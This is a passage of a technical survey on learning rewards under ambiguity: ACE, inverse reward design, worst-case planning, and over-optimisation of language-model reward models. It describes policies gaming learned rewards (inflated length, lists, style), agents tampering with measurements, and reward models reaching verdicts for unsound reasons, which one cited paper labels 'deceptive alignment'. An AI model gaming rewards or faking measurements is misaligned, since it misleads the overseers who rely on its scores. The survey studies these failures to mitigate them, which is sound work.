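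| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with the overseer's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The first row is a useful comparison because an agent that only moves right often hits the coin by accident. Standard training did little better. Using a single answer from the overseer scored about 6 points higher than averaging the reward functions. Averaging still helped because an agent can both collect the coin and go right in most levels. If the two goals conflicted, the average would favour whichever function used larger numbers.

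The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, claims more than these results show. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the researchers don't report how an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels would have done. They also gave the ACE agent 100,000 extra steps of practice in the new levels that the standard agent didn't get. That is few next to the 200 million steps of original training, but comparing the two agents can't separate the effect of the extra practice from that of the better reward.

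Armstrong and one of his co-authors, Rebecca Gorman, work for Aligned AI, a company with a commercial interest in ACE. The 2023 paper calls the algorithm proprietary and doesn't give its loss function, so other researchers could not have repeated the experiment from the description.

### How often the candidates should disagree

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published the loss function for a version of ACE that classifies images and text. They describe ACE as patent pending, and Aligned AI partly funded the work.

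Their main criticism of earlier methods concerns the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled examples on which the true concepts disagree. DivDis suits the roadside pictures, where the mix rate is 50% because half show a person alone or a dog alone. But if lone people and lone dogs together made up only 10% of the pictures, split evenly, correct detectors of people and dogs would usually agree. The mutual information between the detectors would be 0.53 bits, so DivDis's loss would penalise the correct pair and push the heads to disagree more than they should. A similar method, D-BAT, trains the heads to disagree on every unlabelled example, which is right only at a mix rate of 100%.

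ACE requires only a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, each training step does the following:

1. For each unlabelled example, compute the probability that the first head predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the k examples most likely to fall into each of these two groups. The lower bound determines k.
3. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on the selected examples, and leave the other unlabelled examples alone.

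Writing P₁ and P₂ for the heads' probabilities, the loss is the ordinary error on the labelled data plus

(1/k) · Σ [−log P₁(0) − log P₂(1)] + (1/k) · Σ [−log P₁(1) − log P₂(0)]

The first sum runs over the k examples in the first group, and the second runs over the k examples in the other group. Suppose that for a lone dog, the first head gives "stop" a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.7. The probability that the first head predicts "drive on" and the second predicts "stop" is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. If no other example scores higher, ACE selects this one, and it adds −log 0.6 − log 0.7, or 0.87, to the first sum. Training then lowers that number by moving the first head towards "drive on" and the second towards "stop". ACE therefore amplifies small existing differences between the heads.

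In a batch of 64 unlabelled examples, a lower bound of 10% split evenly between the groups selects three examples for each. During training, the bound rises gradually from zero to its final value.

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets in which two concepts matched perfectly in the labelled data, and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 10% to 100%. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. These tests show only whether the right candidate was present, because the researchers used correct test labels to match each head to a concept. They did not test whether a few human labels would be enough to pick it out.

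In a harder test of ACE, some labelled examples break the correlation. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds, mostly against their expected backgrounds. One head should learn the type of bird and the other the background, even though both train on the bird labels. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column covers the combination of bird and background on which the bird classifier did worst.

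| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

At recognising birds, DivDis and the better version of ACE differ by no more than the variation between runs. ACE is clearly better at learning the second concept, which matters if a person is to choose between two distinct candidates.

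The choice of bound made a 17-point difference in the last column. Daniels and colleagues propose trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. They admit that they set the rule's threshold ad hoc, using knowledge of the true mix rate.

ACE was also tested on a problem closer to that of a wrong reward. A system may learn to rate outcomes from several measurements, such as sensor readings, and later face an agent that tampers with them. "The outcome is good" and "the measurements are positive" both fit the trustworthy training data. On one of two benchmarks for this problem, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method at separating real successes from faked ones. On the other, it did worse than that method but substantially better than simple baselines. Unlike the best method, ACE did not use cases in which the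 measurements contradict each other, so it might still work when an agent's tampering produces no contradictions.

### When the unlabelled data lack the new case

All these methods need unlabelled examples of the situation that the labelled data left out. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explained that these examples determine which distinctions the program learns to make. Suppose the labelled pictures show either one 0 above another or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit predicts the label equally well. If the unlabelled pictures include a 0 above a 1, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead include digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful candidates are different.

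Unlabelled data are often easier to get than demonstrations. For example, a roadside camera could film lone dogs without anyone having to drive past them. But the data may still contain few or no rare cases. If one scene in 10,000 shows a lone dog, a collection of 1,000 scenes has a 9.5% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 scenes. Even then, only 0.6% of batches of 64 would include such a scene. So if ACE selected even one scene per batch, it would nearly always train the heads to disagree about a scene on which the right concepts agree.

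### A stated reward as evidence

A different approach, inverse reward design, can account for a situation that appears in no data. It starts with a reward function that a person wrote by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, where it works well. Then the robot encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalize because she never considered it.

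Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's function only as evidence about what she wants, and only in the kind of environment she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote down and w the weights she really wants. The robot infers w in four steps:

1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimised w̃, and computes the average total of each feature along the way. This list of totals is φ̃.
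2. The true value of that behaviour is w · φ̃. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a function that leads to valuable behaviour, with a probability proportional to exp(β · w · φ̃). A larger β means a more reliable designer.
3. To turn this into a probability, the robot divides by Z(w), the sum of the same expression over every function Alice could have written. Without this division, weights that give a high reward to everything would always look likely.
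4. Bayes' rule then combines the result with the prior probability of the weights, P(w):

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

For example, suppose Alice could write only two reward functions. One penalises grass and leads to an eight-step path over dirt. The other has no penalty for grass and leads to a six-step path that crosses four cells of it. The true reward for each step is −1, and β = 1. If each cell of grass adds a further −2, the paths are worth −8 and −14, so Alice would write the first function with a probability of 0.998. If grass doesn't affect the true reward, the paths are worth −8 and −6, and the probability is 0.12. Seeing her write the first function therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by 8.4.

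Neither path crosses lava, so the four values above are the same whether the penalty for lava is 0 or 100. Alice's choice therefore provides no evidence about lava. The robot's beliefs about lava do not change when it sees her function, even though the function gives lava a weight of zero.

The same calculation applies to features that always occur together. If two sensors always agree in training, their totals in φ̃ are equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the result, as with the person and the dog in the two-weight example.

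Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every function that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible functions. The other treats the behaviour that Alice's function produces in training as β demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

### Average-case and worst-case planning

A robot may cross lava even if it assigns some probability to lava being harmful. Suppose it gets a reward of 20 for reaching its target and loses 1 per step. A short route takes four steps but crosses a strip of unknown terrain, while a long one takes ten steps over dirt. The robot has two candidate reward functions. One has no penalty for crossing the strip, and the other, which has a probability of 5%, subtracts 100.

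| Choice | Reward if harmless | Reward if harmful | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 16 | −84 | 11 | −84 |
| Long route | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route and would switch to the long one only if the chance of harm rose above 6%. One that maximises the worst case takes the long route however small that chance is, as long as the harmful candidate is on its list.

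In practice, the list is a random sample from the posterior, so the "worst case" is only the worst of the candidates drawn. With a 5% chance of harm, 50 samples have an 8% chance of containing no harmful candidate. If the chance of harm is 1%, that chance rises to 61%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of applying the worst-case rule. The first picks one worst candidate for the whole trajectory. The second picks the worst candidate separately at each step, which is more pessimistic because different steps can use different candidates. Choosing at each step was substantially more robust in their tests, and they suggest this is because a single candidate rarely assigns the worst value to every type of terrain.

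The rule also needs a point of comparison, which the average does not. In the table, that point was staying put, which scored zero under both candidates. If the robot instead measured every option against the short route, that route would score zero under both. The long route would score −6 if the strip were harmless and +94 if it were harmful. Its worst case would be −6, so the same rule would now send the robot across the unknown strip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried points of comparison including the starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how much reward is available in the environment overall. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the close resemblance between their training and test maps.

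### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the approach on a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate input for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided it. In a related test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went more often to places where the two sensors agreed.

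A more realistic version gave the robot 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, with no separate input for lava. The experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled examples of dirt, grass and target. With inverse reward design, the robot avoided lava about as well as in the easy version, even though none of the examples used to fit the reward contained lava.

The method did worse when the robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target. Lava fits none of these categories, so the classifier sometimes gave the planner a confident but wrong label of "target". This is a serious limitation because many robots process their camera images with a classifier before planning. The experimenters also chose the written rewards themselves instead of using real designers, and people's mistakes may follow patterns that the model doesn't allow for.

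### When caution stops the agent

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that would avoid an unfamiliar "giant pot of gold" just as it avoids lava. In Breakout, a similarly cautious use of B-REX would have ranked the best policy last.

If the long route in the example is closed, a robot that plans for the average still takes the short one, since its average reward of 11 is better than the 0 for staying put. A robot that plans for the worst case stays where it is. In a new building or city, almost every route may cross something unfamiliar, so a worst-case planner might never move.

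The four reward functions for the car show a milder version. Suppose stopping costs 0.3 in wasted time, and the car considers all four functions equally likely:

| Scene | Average reward for driving on | Worst reward for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | −0.75 | −1 |
| Dog alone | −0.5 | −1 |
| Plastic bag | −0.25 | −1 |

The car stops for a lone person or dog and drives past the bag, as intended, if it plans for the average of the four functions. If it plans for the worst case, it also brakes for litter, because one of the functions requires it. In fast traffic, an unnecessary stop could cause an accident. Worst-case planning is therefore safe only if the agent has a harmless fallback action.

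The average gives the right answer here only because the four functions are equally likely and the penalty for stopping is between 0.25 and 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding when to ask the designer a question. In the route example, the answer to one question about the strip would let the robot either take the short route with confidence or rule it out.

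### One policy for all the rewards that fit

An agent still has to act when no one can answer its questions and there are no unlabelled data. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for a sensible rule for this case. Their agent sees demonstrations in one environment and must act in another, where actions may have different effects and some states may be off limits. It knows how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on reward, but a whole "feasible set" of rewards still fits the demonstrations.

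Lazzati and Metelli group existing methods by how each handles the set of rewards that fit the data. Most IRL methods pick any reward in the set, which may not be the right one. At the other extreme, their earlier paper *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) minimises the largest possible regret. They now consider this rule potentially too conservative, and it is generally hard to compute. A third group minimises the average regret over the set, and Lazzati and Metelli favour this compromise.

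To minimise average regret, the agent can average the reward functions and plan as usual with the result, called the centroid. For any one reward function, a policy's regret is the best achievable total reward minus the policy's own total. The best achievable total doesn't depend on which policy the agent chooses, so minimising average regret means maximising the policy's average total. That total is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, so its average over the reward functions equals the policy's total under the centroid.

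The average depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to every function whose values lie between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the agent has seen any demonstration. They instead use a set of rewards in which each policy the demonstrator might follow is assigned the same volume of rewards. These volumes are equal in the environment of the demonstrations, but may not be in the new one.

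With this weighting, the average reward has a short formula. The table gives it for states the demonstrator visited, leaving out changes of scale that don't affect the best policy.

| How the demonstrator chooses | Average reward for an action |
|---|---|
| Always optimally | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for any other |
| With errors, taking future errors into account | log(probability of the action) |
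| With errors, but as if all later choices will be optimal | log(probability of the action / probability of the most common action) |

If a demonstrator who makes errors turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, the second row gives −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, and the third gives 0 for left and −1.39 for right. For an optimal demonstrator, the method gives every action in an unvisited state a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions.

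If the assumption about how the demonstrator chooses is correct, planning with any of these averages in the original environment produces a policy that is also optimal under the demonstrator's true reward. The optimal case needs little data. For example, if the demonstrator visits 100 states and reaches the rarest of them in a tenth of the trajectories, 76 trajectories are enough to recover the average reward exactly with 95% probability.

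The guarantee is much weaker for a demonstrator who makes errors. With the same 100 states, five actions, a smallest action probability of 5% and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of about 36 million trajectories. The method may need far fewer, but the guarantee offers little assurance for datasets of realistic size.

In simulations on a grid of 100 cells, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement actions and sometimes blocked cells. The resulting policies steered the agent back toward the demonstrator's states to repeat the same actions there. The researchers did not measure how much true reward the policies earned. They note that the method currently requires a finite table of states, which rules out camera images and most physical robots.

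The person doesn't always want the agent to repeat the demonstrator's actions. In the earlier example with states S, A and B, the demonstrator took action a in S because it led to the good state, A. After the effects of the two actions are swapped, the average reward still gives 1 for a and 0 for b, so the agent keeps choosing a and goes to B on every trip. Fu and colleagues had already found that the reward in the second row of the table can fail in new environments, and restricted the reward to depend on the state alone. Lazzati and Metelli deliberately don't make this assumption. Their average includes people who like action a for its own sake, and without further evidence the agent can't tell whether the person is one of them.

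The rule doesn't help the car decide what to do about a lone dog. The recordings don't include that state, so stopping and driving on each get a reward of 1/2, and the car's choice depends only on where each action leads.

### When the right reward isn't among the candidates

Neither asking nor planning cautiously can recover a reward function that is not among the program's candidates. Inverse reward design, for example, gives no probability to weights outside its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot received terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward. Daniels and colleagues describe a related failure, in which ACE's heads satisfy the loss by disagreeing about features irrelevant to the task.

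The roadside pictures give a simple case. Four rules fit the labelled scenes: stop for people, stop for dogs, stop for either, and stop only for both together. The intended rule is to stop for either. With the four scenes equally common, the mutual information between each pair of rules is:

| Pair of rules | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| People; dogs | 0 bits |
| Either; only both together | 0.12 bits |
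| Any other pair | 0.31 bits |

With two heads, DivDis therefore tends to learn "people" and "dogs", and neither is the intended rule. If the only query is about a lone dog and the person answers "stop", the program keeps the dog head, and the car drives past people who have no dog. A second query about a lone person would at least show that neither head is correct, because each would get one of the two cases wrong.

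A car that kept both heads and stopped whenever either predicted a stop would follow the intended rule in all four scenes. This works even though neither head learned the intended rule, because that rule is also the most cautious of the four rules. If the driver had wanted to stop only for people with dogs, the same policy would make the car stop too often, and the two heads' predictions would not reveal the error.

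## Do reward models for language models fail in the same way?

Reward models for language models fail in much the same way as those for robots and games. People, or another language model, compare two written answers to the same prompt. The data record which answer won, but not whether it won for its accuracy, length, formatting or agreement with the user's opinion. Developers then train the language model (the policy) to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During this training, its answers drift away from those in the comparisons.

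*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The first answer is better because it is sympathetic, but a reward function that only counts bullet points also ranks the pair correctly.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy trains against a learned reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they could compute the true score of any answer. They then trained other reward models on the gold model's choices and optimised policies against those models.

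The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the original policy, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and is back to zero when it reaches 55. The learned reward can keep rising throughout.

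*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their formula to calculate how far extra comparisons would postpone the peak.

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements of the answers replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models also extrapolated more strongly from length.

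### Equal accuracy, different rewards

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much reward models disagree when they fit the same comparisons equally well. The researchers trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model was trained on. They then turned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. For the largest size, the 25 reward models predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

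The reward models disagreed on new answers. The researchers used best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as RLHF changed the policy.

Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble reduced the problem. Summaries selected by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model's scores. The win rate was 87.3% when summaries were selected by the average score of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and 90% when the five came from different pretraining runs.

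But the members of an ensemble often made the same mistake. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists when the reward came from the ensemble, and also when it came from any one of three of its five members. In the training data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so a search for features more common among preferred answers would not have revealed this error. In other tasks, summaries doubled in length, or lost their numbers when the reward was for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's answers had become so different from those in the training comparisons that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

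Ensembles also need a correction because the Bradley-Terry formula does not determine the absolute level of reward for each prompt. If one of two models adds 100 to all its scores, the lower of the two scores almost always comes from the other model, so taking the minimum gives no protection. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this freedom with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

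Later researchers looked for ensembles that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including ones that attach many output layers to one shared network and ones that average the parameters of several reward models. But the experiments with different pretraining runs suggest that models built on one shared base lose some of the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

### What benchmark accuracy can hide

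Accuracy on standard benchmarks is a poor indicator of whether a reward model relies on style. RM-Bench tests this by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. In its hard cases, the correct answer has the plainer style. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. It ranked 91.9% of the easy cases correctly but only 13.6% of the hard ones, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

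A second reward model, trained on a public dataset's own labels, ranked 43.2% of the hard cases correctly. The two models differed by only 3.5 points on RewardBench, a more general test (70.3% and 73.8%), so most of the difference in how style affected them did not show up there.

Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict the results of optimisation. Lai and colleagues report that RewardBench 2's developers found its scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but often failed to predict a policy's quality after RLHF.

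### Answer pairs that change one attribute

Developers can make comparisons more informative by creating pairs that separate the features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a method called Crome uses another language model to do this:

1. The language model identifies attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
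2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, while trying to change little else. The better version counts as preferred.
3. The program pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the question, so the program labels them as a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the program keeps those on which it is wrong or uncertain.
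5. A new reward model trains on the original comparisons and the remaining new ones.

For a tied pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If one of the answers is longer or has more headings, training therefore pushes the reward model to give it no credit for that. Nobody has to list the misleading features in advance.

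The tie label is wrong when the difference between two answers matters regardless of the question. For example, an insulting answer is still insulting when it is off-topic. These wrong labels caused no obvious harm in the tests, where accuracy on safety questions rose.

With a base model of 9 billion parameters, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method of adding artificial comparisons. On a different base model, Crome beat RRM by only 1.1 points. When a weaker language model wrote the new pairs for the 9-billion-parameter model, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, so part of the benefit probably came from the stronger model's knowledge.

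Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on reWordBench, which paraphrases the test examples or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning. Crome beat RRM and ordinary training on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

They didn't train a policy with RLHF. In best-of-n selection, GPT-4 compared Crome's choices with those of an ordinary reward model:

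| Answers to choose from | Crome's choice better | Ordinary model's choice better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of the time in both rows, so its lead looks larger with more answers only because ties become rarer. Best-of-n selection is also fairly mild optimisation. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.5 for 32 answers, while RLHF reached much larger divergences in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

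RM-Distiller uses smaller edits. In one example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list called L, and the rejected answer recommends L[0]. A teacher model changes this to L[-1] and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The original and edited answers have nearly the same length and style, so those features can't explain why one is preferred. RM-Distiller also trains the reward model on the size of the teacher's score differences and continues training it to generate text, so the overall results do not isolate the effect of the edits.

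### Adding a written critique

ReCouPLe used stated reasons to separate parts of a robot's reward, but most methods for language models add a critique as text. SynRM attaches a teacher's critique to each answer, in training and in use, and scores the two together. CLoud trains the reward model to write its own critique before giving a score.

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training and RM-Distiller. All four used the same small base model and 10,000 examples from the same dataset, and those that needed a teacher used GPT-4o. The table gives accuracies in percent.

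| Method | RewardBench, GPT-4o labels | RewardBench, dataset's labels | RM-Bench hard cases, GPT-4o labels | RM-Bench hard cases, dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 70.3 | 73.8 | 13.6 | 43.2 |
| Teacher's critique attached (SynRM) | 75.4 | 82.2 | 25.1 | 40.3 |
| Own critique, then score (CLoud) | 64.2 | 68.7 | 18.9 | 45.4 |
| Minimal edits and other signals (RM-Distiller) | 79.5 | 83.6 | 32.2 | 42.0 |

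SynRM raised the general score but did not consistently reduce the influence of style. CLoud lowered the general score with both sets of labels, perhaps because a model with only 3 billion parameters writes poor critiques. With the dataset's own labels, every method still got fewer than half of the hard cases right.

Larger systems now often use generative reward models, which write a critique or apply a rubric and then name the better answer. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects as the mainstream way to train general-purpose versions. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. In the example of the failed presentation, a critique that praises the bullet points gets the same reward as one that praises the sympathy, provided both reach the same verdict.

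### Does the reason constrain the verdict?

Lai and colleagues tested how often generative reward models reach the right verdict for a reason that doesn't match a reference. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each critique contained the decisive point. The table shows results for several 2025 models on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with detailed human feedback.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with a mismatched reason |
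|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B, which writes a rubric first | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the correct verdicts only. Writing a rubric first did not guarantee that a model's reason matched the reference, but Lai and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatched reasons may still be sound. Gemini 3 Pro also scored best on this measure, with 5.6% mismatched. That is unsurprising because it wrote the references and judged the matches, though the researchers checked its judgements against those of human annotators.

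*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, compared models' reasons for their judgments with reasons that people had given. The team split each person's feedback into separate points, asked a model for its five main reasons, and used another language model to match the two lists one to one. In an example about advertisements of at most 100 characters, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right answer. The o3 model checked the length and identified a missing product name, and it matched three of the four human reasons. The smaller o3-mini listed as strengths the emojis and the answer's own claim to be under 100 characters, and it matched none. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons on average.

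Wang and colleagues then varied the training signal. Their combined reward equaled the critique's score if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The score depended on how many human reasons the critique contained and how early they came.

| Training | Human reasons recovered | Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 17.8% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 62.0% |
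| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdicts improved them during training about as much as rewarding verdicts and reasons together, but it made the reasons worse. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own critique. Unless training rewards both together, a model can therefore give good verdicts for bad reasons, or verdicts that don't follow from its reasons.

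Wang and colleagues call reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason "deceptive alignment". Mahmud and colleagues similarly call some reward functions "deceptive". The evidence doesn't imply an intent to deceive in either case.

Even a critique that matches human reasons may not have caused the verdict. A model could choose an answer because it is longer, then write the justification that a person would probably give. To test for this, an experimenter could replace the critique with one that supports the other answer and see whether the verdict changes. The experimenter could also add filler to the worse answer. If the verdict changed but the critique never mentioned length, the critique would have omitted something that affected the choice.

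RM-OPD gives more detailed guidance on the critique. It trains separate expert models for mathematics, code and safety. A student model then writes critiques and learns to make each word more or less likely based on the relevant expert's probabilities. The expert can also see a rubric hidden from the student, such as "check functional correctness". The method improved average benchmark accuracy by about 5% relative to ordinary mixed training. But the experts themselves learned from correct verdicts and a required format, and were not rewarded for giving the right reasons.

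### Results after policy training

How often a reward model's reasons match may predict its effect on the trained policy better than its accuracy does. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of a language model, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's quality improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, which had far more mismatched reasons.

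The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B further as a reward model. Their own method, R-Align, gave a reward only when the verdict was correct and another language model judged that the reason matched the reference. The last column shows how a policy trained with each version of the reward model scored on average across eight benchmarks. Before RLHF, the policy scored 53.9.

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Mismatched reasons | Policy's average score |
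|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Verdict and reason (R-Align) | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The gains came mainly from general conversation and writing tasks, while math scores fell slightly. With a smaller reward model, verdict-only training led to a worse policy than no further training (57.6 against 58.1), and R-Align led to a better one (59.7).

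Lai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37 between a reward model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the quality of the resulting policy. When they counted only correct verdicts with matching reasons, the correlation was 0.95. But this contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, and recalculating from the other six policies gives 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for matching reasons. Matching reasons are also the better predictor on the other two benchmarks without RRM-32B, though six policies are too few for a precise estimate.

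Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts. In creative writing, the policy scored 62.0% after training with a verdict-only reward model and 69.1% with one that had also learned from human reasons. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

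Another kind of explanation identifies the comparisons behind a high reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, use this to repair a policy after RLHF:

1. A separate reward model scores the policy's answers to 500 prompts, and the program flags those below a threshold set with human evaluations.
2. For each flagged answer, the program takes the features that the original reward model computed just before its final score. The score is a weighted sum of these features.
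3. It represents each training comparison by the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one.
4. It collects the closest comparisons until a weighted average of their differences reproduces the flagged answer's features, or comes as near to them as any such average can.
5. It reverses the reward model's training on those comparisons, a process called unlearning.
6. It trains the policy on the corrected reward for the flagged prompts, while a KL penalty limits changes on the others.

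Suppose the reward model has two features with weights of 0.5 and 1. A flagged answer with features (2, 1) then gets a reward of 2. Two comparisons have feature differences of (3, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (2, 1). Their reward differences of 1.5 and 2.5 average to 2, so together the comparisons account for the flagged answer's reward.

On new dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred a small model's repaired answers to the same model's answers before RLHF 78.5% of the time, up from 68.0% without the repair. For a larger model's summaries, the figure rose from 68.4% to 72.5%. Liu and colleagues also report results from the reward model that had flagged the bad answers, but GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because GPT-4 wasn't used to flag them. The main comparison is with the unrepaired policy, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from unlearning these particular comparisons and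 how much from extra training on prompts known to cause trouble.

Unlearning suits errors caused by misleading comparisons, which Liu and colleagues study, but it cannot supply missing ones. For example, tracing the car's mistake with a lone dog would lead back to the correct recordings of people with dogs. Unlearning those recordings could make the car less likely to stop for people too.

### Inferring a reward from a language model

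IRL can also infer a reward from demonstrated answers or from a trained language model. When a model generates text, the state is the prompt and the words so far, the action is the next word, and together they determine the next state. A simple form of Skalse and colleagues' result for demonstrators who make random errors therefore applies. The demonstrations determine the reward of each word only up to potential shaping, but they determine the total reward of a complete answer up to a constant for each prompt, provided that the demonstrator had some chance of writing that answer.

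For a model trained by RLHF, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be turned round to give

reward = λ · log(new probability / old probability) + constant for the prompt

Direct preference optimisation, the best-known direct alignment algorithm, is based on this relation. Suppose training raises answer A's probability from 2% to 6% and lowers answer B's from 2% to 1%. With λ = 0.1, A's reward must be 0.18 higher than B's. If λ is unknown, only the relative sizes of such differences can be recovered. Without the original model, it's impossible to tell whether A is common because training rewarded it or because it was already common.

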